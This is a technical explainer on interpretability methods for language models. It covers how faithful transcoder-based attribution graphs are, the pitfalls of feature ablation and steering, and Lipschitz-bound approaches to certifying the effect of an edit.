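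A transcoder can also match the original model's outputs while computing them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this with a toy network that computes a Boolean function in several steps. The cross-layer transcoder matched the network's behaviour with single-step circuits. The sparsity penalty encourages this because a feature that is already active can write to later layers while adding little to the penalty. A proof about this replacement model could correctly show that the intermediate results have no influence on the answer, even though the original network depends on them.

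### Two scores, and why they bound nothing

Researchers usually summarise how much of a graph the error nodes account for with two scores that Ameisen and colleagues introduced. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, spell out the definitions. First take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total going into its target:

$$\hat A_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{u\to v}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{u'\to v}|}$$

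Then add up the paths of every length:

$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat A)^{-1} - I$$

The entry $B_{v,u}$ is the total influence of node $u$ on node $v$. Every path into the output logit $o$ starts at either a token or an error node, and the influences of all these starting points on $o$ sum to 1. The replacement score is the tokens' share:

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{o,u}$$

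The completeness score looks at one node at a time. Let $f_v$ be the fraction of node $v$'s incoming influence that comes directly from tokens and features. The score averages these fractions, weighting each node by its influence on the logit and giving the logit itself a weight of 1:

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{o,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{o,v}}$$

If $h_t$ in the small example were the output logit, the incoming edges would have absolute values of 2, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The replacement score would be $3.8/4.1$, or about 0.93, and completeness would be about 0.95. The two scores differ much more in larger graphs, because a path that starts at an error node lowers the replacement score even if it then passes through ten features.

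Zhuo and colleagues report an average replacement score of 0.617 and completeness of 0.902 over 100 prompts on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Their transcoder activates 360 features per token and leaves 27 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on two smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Because the models differ, the higher scores don't show that the second transcoder design is better.

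Errors can determine the output even when the scores are high. Suppose a logit has feature edges of 10 and −9.5 and an error edge of −1, and that no errors feed into the features. Both scores are then at least 0.95, since the features account for 19.5 of the 20.5 units of absolute weight. The features alone would give a logit of 0.5, but the error makes it −0.5. Taking absolute values hides the cancellation between the features, and dividing by the total removes the units needed to state an effect.

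The scores also describe only unmodified runs. An error node with a small edge on the recorded prompt may represent a part of the MLP that reacts strongly when someone ablates a feature, and the scores don't measure that reaction, even when averaged over 100 prompts.

These scores do not even reliably track how well the replacement model reproduces the original's outputs. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, a clear improvement, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705.

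Reconstruction error can mislead in the same way. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction for their combined output. This reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, yet the resulting replacement model's predictions were closer to the original model's. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. A bound depends on how the part that a transcoder misses can affect the chosen output, which average squared error doesn't measure.

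### Removing a feature that writes to many layers

Ameisen and colleagues warn that ablating a cross-layer feature by running the original model and subtracting the feature's contribution at each layer can count the same effect twice.

In the small example, subtracting 1.0 at layer 1 lowers the input to the second MLP from 3.2 to 2.2, which by itself reduces the MLP's output from 0.7 to 0. Subtracting the feature's layer 2 contribution as well takes the output to −0.8. The stream at layer 3 is then 1.4, a fall of 2.5, although the feature contributed only 1.8. The layer 2 decoder estimates the second MLP's response to the same information, so subtracting its contribution on top of the MLP's own response partly counts the same effect twice. The excess can grow large over many layers.

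Their remedy, constrained patching, computes the altered MLP outputs in advance. To change a feature's activation from $z$ to $z'$, they choose a range of layers and fix each MLP output in it at

$$\tilde y^\ell = y^\ell + (z'-z)\,d^\ell$$

where $y^\ell$ comes from the unmodified run. MLPs inside the range can't react to the change, so nothing counts twice. After the last layer of the range the model runs normally, except that attention patterns stay frozen, and the feature's decoders for later layers play no part. In the example, patching layers 1 and 2 gives outputs of 0.2 and −0.1 and a stream of 2.1, which is a fall of exactly 1.8.

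When the range reaches up to the target feature and attention is frozen, the direct effect is guaranteed to match the edge weight, because the experiment adds the same vectors as the edge formula. Ameisen and colleagues point this out, and regard the knock-on effects further along as the real test.

The measured effect depends on where the range of layers used for the intervention ends. For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The features for "Analytics" act mostly through later features that promote the acronym, from layer 13 onwards. A range that covers those later features holds them fixed and blocks much of the effect. The experiments on this prompt used whichever end layer suppressed the logit most. They also set features to the negative of their original activation, since setting them to zero often changed the output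 too little.

Iterative patching lets a change to one feature affect later features inside the range. The researcher changes the feature, recomputes the features at each later layer in the range from the altered stream, and then puts the resulting stream back into the original model. The method captures these knock-on effects only as the transcoder represents them, and repeated encoding and decoding can make errors cascade. Hanna and colleagues made iterative patching the default in their open-source circuit-tracing library, which also offers constrained patching. Two researchers who use the library to set the same feature to the same value can therefore get different effects if they choose different patching methods.

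Constrained patching is the easier of the two to use in a proof. If the normalization denominators and the attention patterns are both fixed, the change in the stream at the end of the range is a known linear function of $z'-z$, and only the layers after that need bounding. It is awkward as an edit to a deployed model because it requires the MLP outputs from an unmodified run on the same prompt. A feature from an ordinary transcoder writes to a single layer, so one subtraction removes its contribution, and the later layers then run normally on the edited stream.

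## Why an attribution graph is a local account

The contributions in an attribution graph sum exactly on the prompt it was built from. Researchers usually want to use the graph to predict what happens when they switch a feature off. But switching the feature off changes the values that the graph holds frozen, and each of them can make the prediction wrong in a different way.

### Three answers for one ablation

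The toy model from earlier has the output

$$y = h_1 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)$$

Set $h_2=0.5$ and treat the two ReLU terms as the model's MLP. Suppose a transcoder has learned only the first term, as a feature $z=\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1)$ that writes $2z$ to the output. With $h_1=1$, $z$ is 0.5 and contributes 1. The two terms cancel, so the true MLP output is 0 and the error node is −1. The local replacement model's output is $1+1-1=1$, which exactly matches the original model's output.

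Now ablate the feature that writes $h_1$, so that $h_1=0$. There are three ways to work out the result:

| Method | $h_1$ | From $z$ | Error | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic on the graph | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| Rerunning the local replacement model | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Running the original model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The preactivation of $z$ falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and the linear arithmetic carries that negative value through to the output. Rerunning the local replacement model applies the threshold, so $z$ is zero, but the model still adds the −1 that corrected for $z$ when $z$ was active. In the original model both ReLUs are off, so no correction is needed.

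A smaller step doesn't remove the error. If $h_1$ falls by only 0.1, no feature crosses its threshold, but the graph and the local replacement model both give an effect of 0.3, while the true effect is 0.1. Ameisen and colleagues liken the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. The comparison slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because a first-order Taylor approximation also has the right slope at that point, while the local replacement model is only guaranteed to have the right value.

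### Thresholds and errors in real models

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often features cross their thresholds in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two small open models, using pairs of sparse autoencoders on neighbouring layers. Most were TopK autoencoders, which keep the 16 or 32 features with the highest encoder scores at each position and set the rest to zero. Zeroing a single feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for about three quarters or more of the squared change in activations.

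A graph that keeps the original set of active features misses every feature that newly becomes active. On one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, its median error was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. When Li added the same linear predictions to the scores of all features, active and inactive, and picked the top 16 again, the error fell to 0.121. So the linear predictions were fairly good, and most of the error came from keeping the selection fixed.

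The problem is much milder for ReLU autoencoders, where the ordinary graph's error was 0.075. When a ReLU feature switches on, its value rises from zero, while a TopK feature's value jumps to a sizeable level. The JumpReLU features in Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders also jump, but each has its own threshold, so one feature can't turn another off just by outranking it. Li did not test JumpReLU features, and the TopK percentages may not apply to them.

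Features that are inactive on a prompt normally have no node in its graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph omits them, even though the main effect of an ablation may be to release them from suppression. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about known people with prompts about invented ones, such as "Michael Batkin".

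More accurate predictions of the features can lead to less accurate predictions of the output. Li inserted each set of predicted activations into Pythia-70M, kept the autoencoder's reconstruction error at its old value, and ran the remaining layers on a subject-verb agreement task. Predictions from the ordinary graph were off by 0.146 logits on average, those from the improved graph by 0.285, and a baseline that assumed the ablation had no effect by 0.237.

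The frozen error explains this result. When one feature replaces another, the decoded activation typically changes 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's real activation. In the unfrozen model, the reconstruction error changes at the same time and cancels the excess. Freezing the error leaves the excess in place. This is the same fault as the step from 2 to 1 in the toy model, and describing the features more accurately does not fix it.

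### Attention and normalization

Freezing attention patterns leaves out any effect a feature has by changing attention weights. Suppose an attention head reads from two positions with scores of 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the value is 10 at the first position and 0 at the second, the head's output is 8.8. If one feature at the first position produces the whole score of 2 but adds nothing to the value, its edge through this head is zero. Yet ablating that feature makes the scores equal, which lowers the head's output to 5.

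Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The original attribution graph contains a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the graphs to cover attention scores and found features for the name of an aunt or uncle at the "Sally" token. They suppressed those features only where selected heads compute their attention scores, without changing the values those heads carry. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. The intervention would have had no effect if the attention patterns had been frozen.

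Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to get this result, and they suspect that other heads compensate by attending where they previously didn't. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads. A bound that ignores compensation can be too high or too low, because attention can transmit an ablation's effect or undo it.

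The shifts in attention are often small. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* reports experiments that zeroed features whose weights suggested they attract attention from later tokens. This typically changed the attention they received by about 0.001, averaged over 50 to 80 later positions, although that was 9 to 37 times the change for comparable features. The shift at one position may still be large when the average is small, and a worst-case proof has to allow for that.

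Normalization causes a different problem, because removing one vector rescales everything else. Suppose the stream is $(3,4)$ and normalization divides it by its length, 5, to give $(0.6,0.8)$. Deleting the first entry leaves $(0,4)$, which has length 4 and normalizes to $(0,1)$. With the old denominator, the result would be $(0,0.8)$, so the change in denominator makes the second entry 25% larger. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) classes this as a form of self-repair, since removing one component amplifies the rest.

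The error can be large even at the last step before the logits. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) subtracted each attention head's output from GPT-2 Small's final residual stream. They compared the true change in the correct token's logit with the change calculated with LayerNorm's denominator held at its original value. Across 1,000 text sequences, the average discrepancy was 49 percent of the average true effect. The error is worse for some "entropy neurons", which adjust the model's confidence largely by changing the final denominator. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), ablating some of these neurons with the denominator fixed showed only a small fraction of their real effect on the model's loss.

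Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-2 models to work with constant denominators instead of varying ones. This made the models' predictions slightly worse but reduced the 49 percent discrepancy to exactly zero. However, it did not significantly improve the accuracy of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation anywhere in the network. Other nonlinearities evidently caused most of that method's errors.

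### The right output by a different route

Even if someone unfroze everything and recomputed it correctly, the transcoder could still have learned a mechanism different from that of the MLP it replaces. The cross-layer transcoder described earlier, for example, collapsed several steps of Boolean logic into one.

Ordinary transcoders can do this too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. When the training data were random, the transcoder learned the right features, two for each input. Olah then made about 5 percent of the data copies of a single point, with 1 in the first three inputs and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now devoted a feature to that point:

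$$y \leftarrow y + p\,\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

where $p$ is the repeated point and $\lambda$ and $b$ are constants. The feature recognises $p$ and writes $p$. This satisfies the sparsity penalty, since one active feature is cheaper than three, and it gets the output right. But at $p$ each of the first three outputs now seems to depend on all three inputs, when in the real network each depends on one. An attribution graph for this point would contain edges for influences that don't exist.

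Olah suggests fixing this by penalising the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, so that training rewards matching slopes as well as outputs. In the toy network, this penalty removed the memorised feature. It would also penalise the transcoder in the 3, 2, 1 example, whose slope is 3 when the true slope is 1. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where part of the Jacobian may be a by-product of concepts sharing neurons.

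### How closely the two models respond

Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness as how similarly a replacement model and the original model respond to perturbations. They measured it in several ways for their 18-layer research model.

The first tests checked the graph's influence scores, which combine paths of every length. On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated each feature and measured how far the output distribution moved. A feature's influence on the logit predicted this movement best, followed by its direct edges and then its activation. The researchers also measured how each ablation changed later features, using constrained patching over three layers, starting from the layer where the ablated feature reads its input. The Spearman correlation between influence and these changes was 0.72.

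A Spearman correlation of 0.72 is respectable and supports using the graph to decide what to look at, but it is little help in bounding a feature's effect. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it would still be 0.72 if every effect were ten times as large. The comparison also used absolute values, because influence scores have no sign, so it couldn't detect a feature that pushes in the opposite direction from the one its edges indicate.

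A broader test compared whole activation vectors. The researchers perturbed a single token position in both the original model and the local replacement model, in three ways:

- They added a random direction to the residual stream.
- They added a feature's encoder vector, the direction to which that feature is most sensitive.
- They changed the activation of an earlier feature, which they consider the most realistic of the three.

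For each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones in each model and compared the two differences. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized mean squared error about 0.4. At a cosine of 0.8, the normalized error is at least 0.36 even if the predicted change has the best possible length, so nearly all of the error comes from the direction of the predicted change.

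The discrepancies compound in later layers. The predicted direction gradually becomes less accurate, while the size of the predicted change can be badly wrong, particularly with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalization denominators are the cause. They judge predictions reasonably good for a few layers after a perturbation and much worse many layers later. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines and a lower squared error after one layer, but errors then accumulated slightly faster in the largest ones.

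These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers also froze the attention patterns in the original model, so none of the failures in the "Aunt Sally" example could appear. The local replacement model was allowed to switch on features that had been silent, which makes the test somewhat lenient on the graphs' linear arithmetic. The test compares the second row of the toy table with the third and leaves out the first.

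### What would turn an edge into a bound

A first-order prediction becomes a bound once somebody proves how far the truth can stray from it. Let $\varphi(t)$ be the chosen output after a fraction $t$ of the intervention, so that $\varphi(0)$ is the unmodified run, $\varphi(1)$ is the full ablation and the effect is $\Delta=\varphi(0)-\varphi(1)$. Suppose there is a number $K$ such that

$$|\varphi'(t)-\varphi'(0)| \le K t \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } 1$$

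In words, the slope never moves away from its starting value faster than $K$ allows. Then

$$-\varphi'(0)-\tfrac{K}{2} \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; -\varphi'(0)+\tfrac{K}{2}$$

The first-order term is $-\varphi'(0)$, and $K/2$ bounds the error of this linear approximation. An attribution graph gives neither $\varphi'(0)$ nor $K$. Its slope is that of the local replacement model, which was 3 in the toy example, while the original model's slope was 1. The bound $K$ has to hold along the whole path from the unmodified activation to the ablated one, so checking a few points isn't enough.

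Li proves a theorem of this kind for encoder scores. If the Jacobian of the layers in between changes at a limited rate, the error in each predicted score is at most a constant times the square of the intervention's size. Any feature far enough from the cutoff must then stay on or off as predicted. To apply the theorem, Li estimated the rate of change at three points. This check accepted between 59 and 87 percent of the on-or-off predictions, and all of those were correct. Li still calls the check empirical, because the Jacobian might change faster between those points.

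The toy model needs a slightly different argument because the slope of a ReLU jumps between 0 and 1. The slope of $y$ with respect to $h_1$ is $1+2a-2b$, with $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, so it lies between −1 and 3 whatever $h_2$ is. Lowering $h_1$ from 1 to 0 can therefore raise the output by at most 1 or reduce it by at most 3, which is the same range found earlier by solving the model. No single prompt's graph contains this range, because finding it requires bounding the slope over every context at once. Linear bound propagation is designed to do this through many layers without making the range too wide to be useful.

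### A steering limit from three derivatives

In May 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, proposed a cheap way to estimate how far one can steer before the straight-line picture breaks down. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the first three derivatives of the model's loss along the steering direction. For a push of size $\alpha$, the Taylor approximation of the change in loss is

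$$a\alpha + \tfrac12 b\alpha^2 + \tfrac16 c\alpha^3$$

The proposed limit is the $\alpha$ at which the last two terms, taken at their absolute values, add up to a chosen fraction $\tau$ of the first:

$$\tfrac12|b|\alpha^2+\tfrac16|c|\alpha^3=\tau|a|\alpha$$

The default for $\tau$ is one half. Computing the three derivatives takes about three automatic-differentiation passes for each direction on each input.

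In tests of the formula on eight models with 120 inputs each, the correlation between the predicted and measured limits ranged from 0.49 to 0.80, depending on the model. Adding a direction once at full size, as many papers do, usually exceeded the range where the effect is close to linear. In the median combination of model, layer and method, this happened on 92 percent of inputs. A larger push in a steering experiment therefore may not produce more of the concept.

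The author says that the limit doesn't bound anything past the cubic term. In the toy model with $h_2=0.2$ and $h_1=1$, the slope is 1 and the second and third derivatives are zero, so the formula puts no limit on the step. If the slope stayed at 1, lowering $h_1$ to 0.2 would take the output from −0.2 down to −1. As found earlier, the output rises to 0.2 instead, because the slope reverses on the way. Most language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so their higher derivatives are rarely exactly zero, but three derivatives at one point still can't rule out a sharp bend further along. A bound would require a number $M$ that the fourth derivative never exceeds up to $\alpha$. The neglected part would then be at most $M\alpha^4/24$.

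Even a proved limit of this kind would guarantee near-linearity, not safety. On a benchmark where steering has to remove dangerous knowledge without hurting general ability, the standard fixed strength succeeded, although it was between 3 and 54 times the formula's limit. Steering at the limit removed less of the knowledge and still pushed general ability below the required minimum.

### Graphs as hypotheses

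The people who make attribution graphs would accept most of these criticisms. Ameisen and colleagues describe the graphs as sources of hypotheses that must be tested by experiments on the original model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call them "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show the model's general method for adding two numbers.

For 36 + 59, the attribution graph suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the features for the final 6 of 36. The model's answer changed from 95 to 98, keeping the tens digit but ending as though it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. These results are consistent with the two-path hypothesis but don't fully match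 the detailed arithmetic, and it took the experiment to show both.

A rough graph is fine for this purpose because it only has to put the right candidates near the top of the list, and checking it is fast. Li found that recomputing the next layer exactly for 48 interventions took 2.9 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, while the improved graph's predictions took 10.3 milliseconds.

Missing edges in an attribution graph are a particular problem for certification, because a feature without an edge looks harmless and nobody tests it. The "Aunt Sally" features controlled the answer through a route for which the graph had no edge. Someone trying to prove that an ablation has no side effects can use a graph to choose which outputs to check first, but not to rule any out.

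## Lipschitz bounds on the effect of a feature

An attribution graph gives a slope at one prompt. To bound an effect on every prompt in a set, we need an upper limit on the slope across the whole set. A function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, gives such a limit.

Write $G$ for everything the model does after the edit, from the activation $h$ at the edited layer to the chosen output quantity, and $L$ for its Lipschitz constant. An intervention replaces $h$ with $h+\delta$, so by definition

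$$|\Delta| = |G(h)-G(h+\delta)| \le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is $|\alpha|\,\lVert d\rVert$ for additive steering and $z\,\lVert d\rVert$ for ablation. Bounding the effect of ablation therefore also requires an upper bound on the activation $z$, which can be computed from the weights. If a transcoder reads the normalized vector that the MLP receives, and that vector's length is at most $R$, then $z=\text{ReLU}(e\cdot x+b)$ is at most $\lVert e\rVert R+|b|$ on any prompt, where $e$ is the feature's encoder vector and $b$ is its bias.

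Computing the Lipschitz constant $L$ exactly is NP-hard even for plain fully connected networks, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) point out in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, so no known method is fast on every large network. In practice, researchers bound each layer separately and combine the results.

### Combining the layers

The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the rules for combining them:

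- A matrix $W$ has constant $\lVert W\rVert$, its spectral norm, which is the most it can lengthen a vector relative to the vector's original length.
- ReLU has constant 1 and softmax has constant ½. Some earlier papers used 1 for softmax, which is sound but twice as large as necessary.
- If one function follows another, their constants multiply.
- If two functions are added, their constants add.

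An MLP layer with ReLU therefore has a constant of at most $\lVert W_2\rVert\,\lVert W_1\rVert$. A residual connection adds the layer's input to its output, and passing the input through unchanged has constant 1, so the whole step has a constant of at most $1+L_{\text{layer}}$. The bound for all the later layers is

$$L \le \lVert w\rVert \prod_{\ell}(1+L_\ell)$$

where the product runs over every attention and MLP layer after the edit, each taken together with its normalization. The vector $w$ reads off the output quantity, and the final normalization contributes a factor of its own.

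This product grows exponentially with depth. In a model with 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of 1, it is $2^{64}$, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$. If only two attention and two MLP layers follow the edit, the product is 16. So the method is much better suited to features near the end of a model.

The product of the layers' norms also describes a worst case, in which each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, and the next matrix does the reverse. The product of their norms is 100, but together they stretch every vector by a factor of 10.

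### What the absolute value throws away

The toy model from earlier shows another source of looseness. Its output is

$$y = h_1 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)$$

As functions of $h_1$, the three terms have Lipschitz constants 1, 2 and 2. The sum rule gives $L\le5$, and the ablation changes $h_1$ by 1, so the effect lies between −5 and 5. The true range is −1 to 3.

Part of the excess comes from ignoring the minus sign. A Lipschitz constant measures only how far apart outputs move, so $-2\,\text{ReLU}$ has the same constant as $+2\,\text{ReLU}$. Adding the constants assumes that all three terms can move the output in the same direction, but when $h_1$ rises, the last term can only lower $y$. The slope formula found earlier, $1+2a-2b$ with $a$ and $b$ the slopes of the two ReLUs, keeps the signs, so it gave the exact range.

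Even the exact Lipschitz constant, which is 3, would only place the effect between −3 and 3. A Lipschitz bound is always symmetric around zero, so it can bound the size of a side effect but never prove that a feature matters. For example, it cannot show that ablating a feature always lowers a logit, however small the constant is.

Signed slopes can show this if the proof accounts for how the ReLUs depend on each other. Suppose $h_2$ lies between 0.5 and 1. The second ReLU is on only if $h_1>h_2$, and then $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1, so the first is on too. The slope is therefore at least 1, which proves an effect of at least 1. Treating the ReLUs separately would allow a slope of −1. Linear bound propagation keeps some of the ReLUs' shared dependence on the input.

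### Attention

The dot-product attention used in standard transformers has no global Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues prove this with inputs in which one token's vector is zero. In a three-token version that is easy to check, the tokens are the numbers 0, $t$ and $-t$, the score between two tokens is their product, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens.

The token at 0 gives every token a score of 0, so it attends to all three equally and its output is 0. If it moves slightly above 0, its score with $t$ rises and its score with $-t$ falls, which shifts the average towards $t$. The slope of its output is

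$$\frac{2t^2}{3}+\frac13$$

This is 1 for $t=1$, about 67 for $t=10$ and about 6,667 for $t=100$. The first term is the variance of the three tokens, which has no upper bound if the tokens can lie arbitrarily far apart. Kim and colleagues designed a form of attention that uses distances instead of dot products and has a global Lipschitz constant, but someone certifying an existing model has to work with the attention it already has.

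Fortunately, transformers normalize the vectors that attention reads, which limits their length. For vectors of length at most $R$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that a head that attends only to its own and earlier positions, as in most language models, satisfies

$$L \le \sqrt3\,\lVert V\rVert\,\sqrt{\lVert A\rVert^2R^4(n+1)+n}$$

Here $V$ is the head's value matrix, and $A$ combines the query and key matrices that produce its scores. If both norms equal 1 and there are 1,000 tokens with vectors of length 20, the bound for a single head is about 22,000. Castin and colleagues measured vector lengths of about 20 in BERT, an older language model.

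The bound's growth with $\sqrt n$ is real, since Castin and colleagues prove that some inputs reach it, up to a constant factor, at realistic prompt lengths. They also measured the local constant, the steepest slope at a given input, on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. It grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ in BERT, but like $\sqrt n$ on inputs they constructed to be difficult. Those inputs were sequences of vectors that possibly no text produces, but a proof that covers every vector up to length $R$ has to include them.

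Ablating a feature at many positions increases the bound, because the size of the whole intervention is $\lVert d\rVert\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}$. This grows like $\sqrt n$ if the feature is equally active at all $n$ tokens. The bound is smaller for sparse features, since they contribute nothing at positions where they are inactive.

Another bound that Castin and colleagues discuss does not depend on prompt length, but it contains the factor $e^{2\lVert A\rVert R^2}$, which is about $10^{347}$ in the same example. A bound this large is still useful in proofs that only need it to be finite. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) uses Lipschitz bounds to prove that a transformer can take in only a limited amount of new information from a prompt, however long the prompt is. Bounding the side effects of an edit requires a small constant.

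### Using the attention pattern

The bounds above ignore where a head is attending. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, include it. Let $P$ be the matrix of attention weights, $p_i$ its $i$-th row, and $X$ the matrix of all the token vectors. The steepest slope at that input is at most

$$\lVert V\rVert\left(\lVert P\rVert+2\,\lVert X\rVert^2\,\lVert A\rVert\,\max_i\bigl\lVert \operatorname{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^{\top}\bigr\rVert\right)$$

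The last factor measures how easily a head's attention shifts when its scores change. With two tokens weighted $p$ and $1-p$, it equals $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.18 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and about 0.02 for 0.99 and 0.01. It is also small when a head spreads its attention evenly over many tokens. On a large image transformer, this bound was tighter on average over 5,000 images than the earlier ones, even though it can grow faster with the number of tokens.

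A bound computed at one input holds only for very small changes. In an earlier example, a head split its attention 0.88 to 0.12, and ablating a feature made the split even. This raised the factor from 0.21 to 0.5, so a bound that used the original weights could be too low. A sound proof must either use the maximum of 0.5 throughout or bound the attention weights along the whole path from the unmodified activation to the edited one.

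### Normalization

Normalization limits what attention reads, but it can itself be very steep. RMSNorm, a common choice in recent models, divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

$$N(x)=\frac{\gamma\odot x}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2/d_{\text{model}}+\varepsilon}}$$

Here $d_{\text{model}}$ is the number of dimensions in the residual stream, $\gamma$ holds the gains, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The slope is at most the largest gain divided by the denominator. The same bound holds for LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, with the standard deviation in place of the root mean square.

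Normalization is steeper for shorter vectors, and *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) explains that it would have no global Lipschitz constant without the $\varepsilon$ in its denominator. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) derives a constant of $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt\varepsilon$ for LayerNorm with $\varepsilon$. This is about 316 for gains of 1 and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, a common setting. A global bound would include this factor for every attention or MLP layer, which makes it nearly useless in a deep model.

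A local version can be far better. If the residual stream has length at least $r$ on every prompt in the set, and the intervention has length at most $s<r$, then no point on the path is shorter than $r-s$. The constant of RMSNorm along the path is therefore at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}\;\max_i|\gamma_i|}{r-s}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, $r=100$, $s=20$ and gains of 1, this is $64/80=0.8$. The proof then has to show that the lower limit $r$ holds at every token position and in every later layer. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) makes the same point for LayerNorm, where the token with the smallest spread determines the constant, so an average over tokens isn't enough.

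For transformers that normalize after each residual addition, *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) proves that the part of the slope that passes only through normalization shrinks with depth when every normalization factor stays clearly below 1. The proof gives no such limit for the parts that pass through attention, so it doesn't establish that small factors make the whole slope shrink across many layers.

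### Training for a small constant

If existing models have enormous Lipschitz constants, an alternative is to train a model to have a small one. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, using transformers of up to 145 million parameters. They limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They favoured the Muon optimizer because its updates have a known maximum size, which makes it possible to guarantee that a matrix never exceeds its limit.

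They also changed the architecture. They removed normalization, reduced the attention scores and rescaled the MLP's nonlinearity so that its slope never exceeds 1. In place of $x+\text{layer}(x)$ they used a weighted average:

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\text{layer}(x)$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. If the layer has constant 1, so does the average, and nothing doubles. To compute the constant for the whole model, they first bound how large the activations can become, because attention's constant depends on this, and then apply the combination rules layer by layer.

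They measured accuracy as the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly in internet text:

| Model | Certified constant | Accuracy | Largest activation seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norms limited to 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight norms limited to 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms limited to 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |
| Ordinary training | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

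The model with a Lipschitz constant of 10 gives a meaningful guarantee but predicts text badly. The one that matches ordinary training needed four times as much training text, and its constant is too large to rule anything out. On Shakespeare, which is much easier to model, a three-layer transformer reached 60 percent accuracy with a constant below 2. So small constants are possible for simple tasks, but nobody has shown that a model can have one and still match the abilities of a modern language model.

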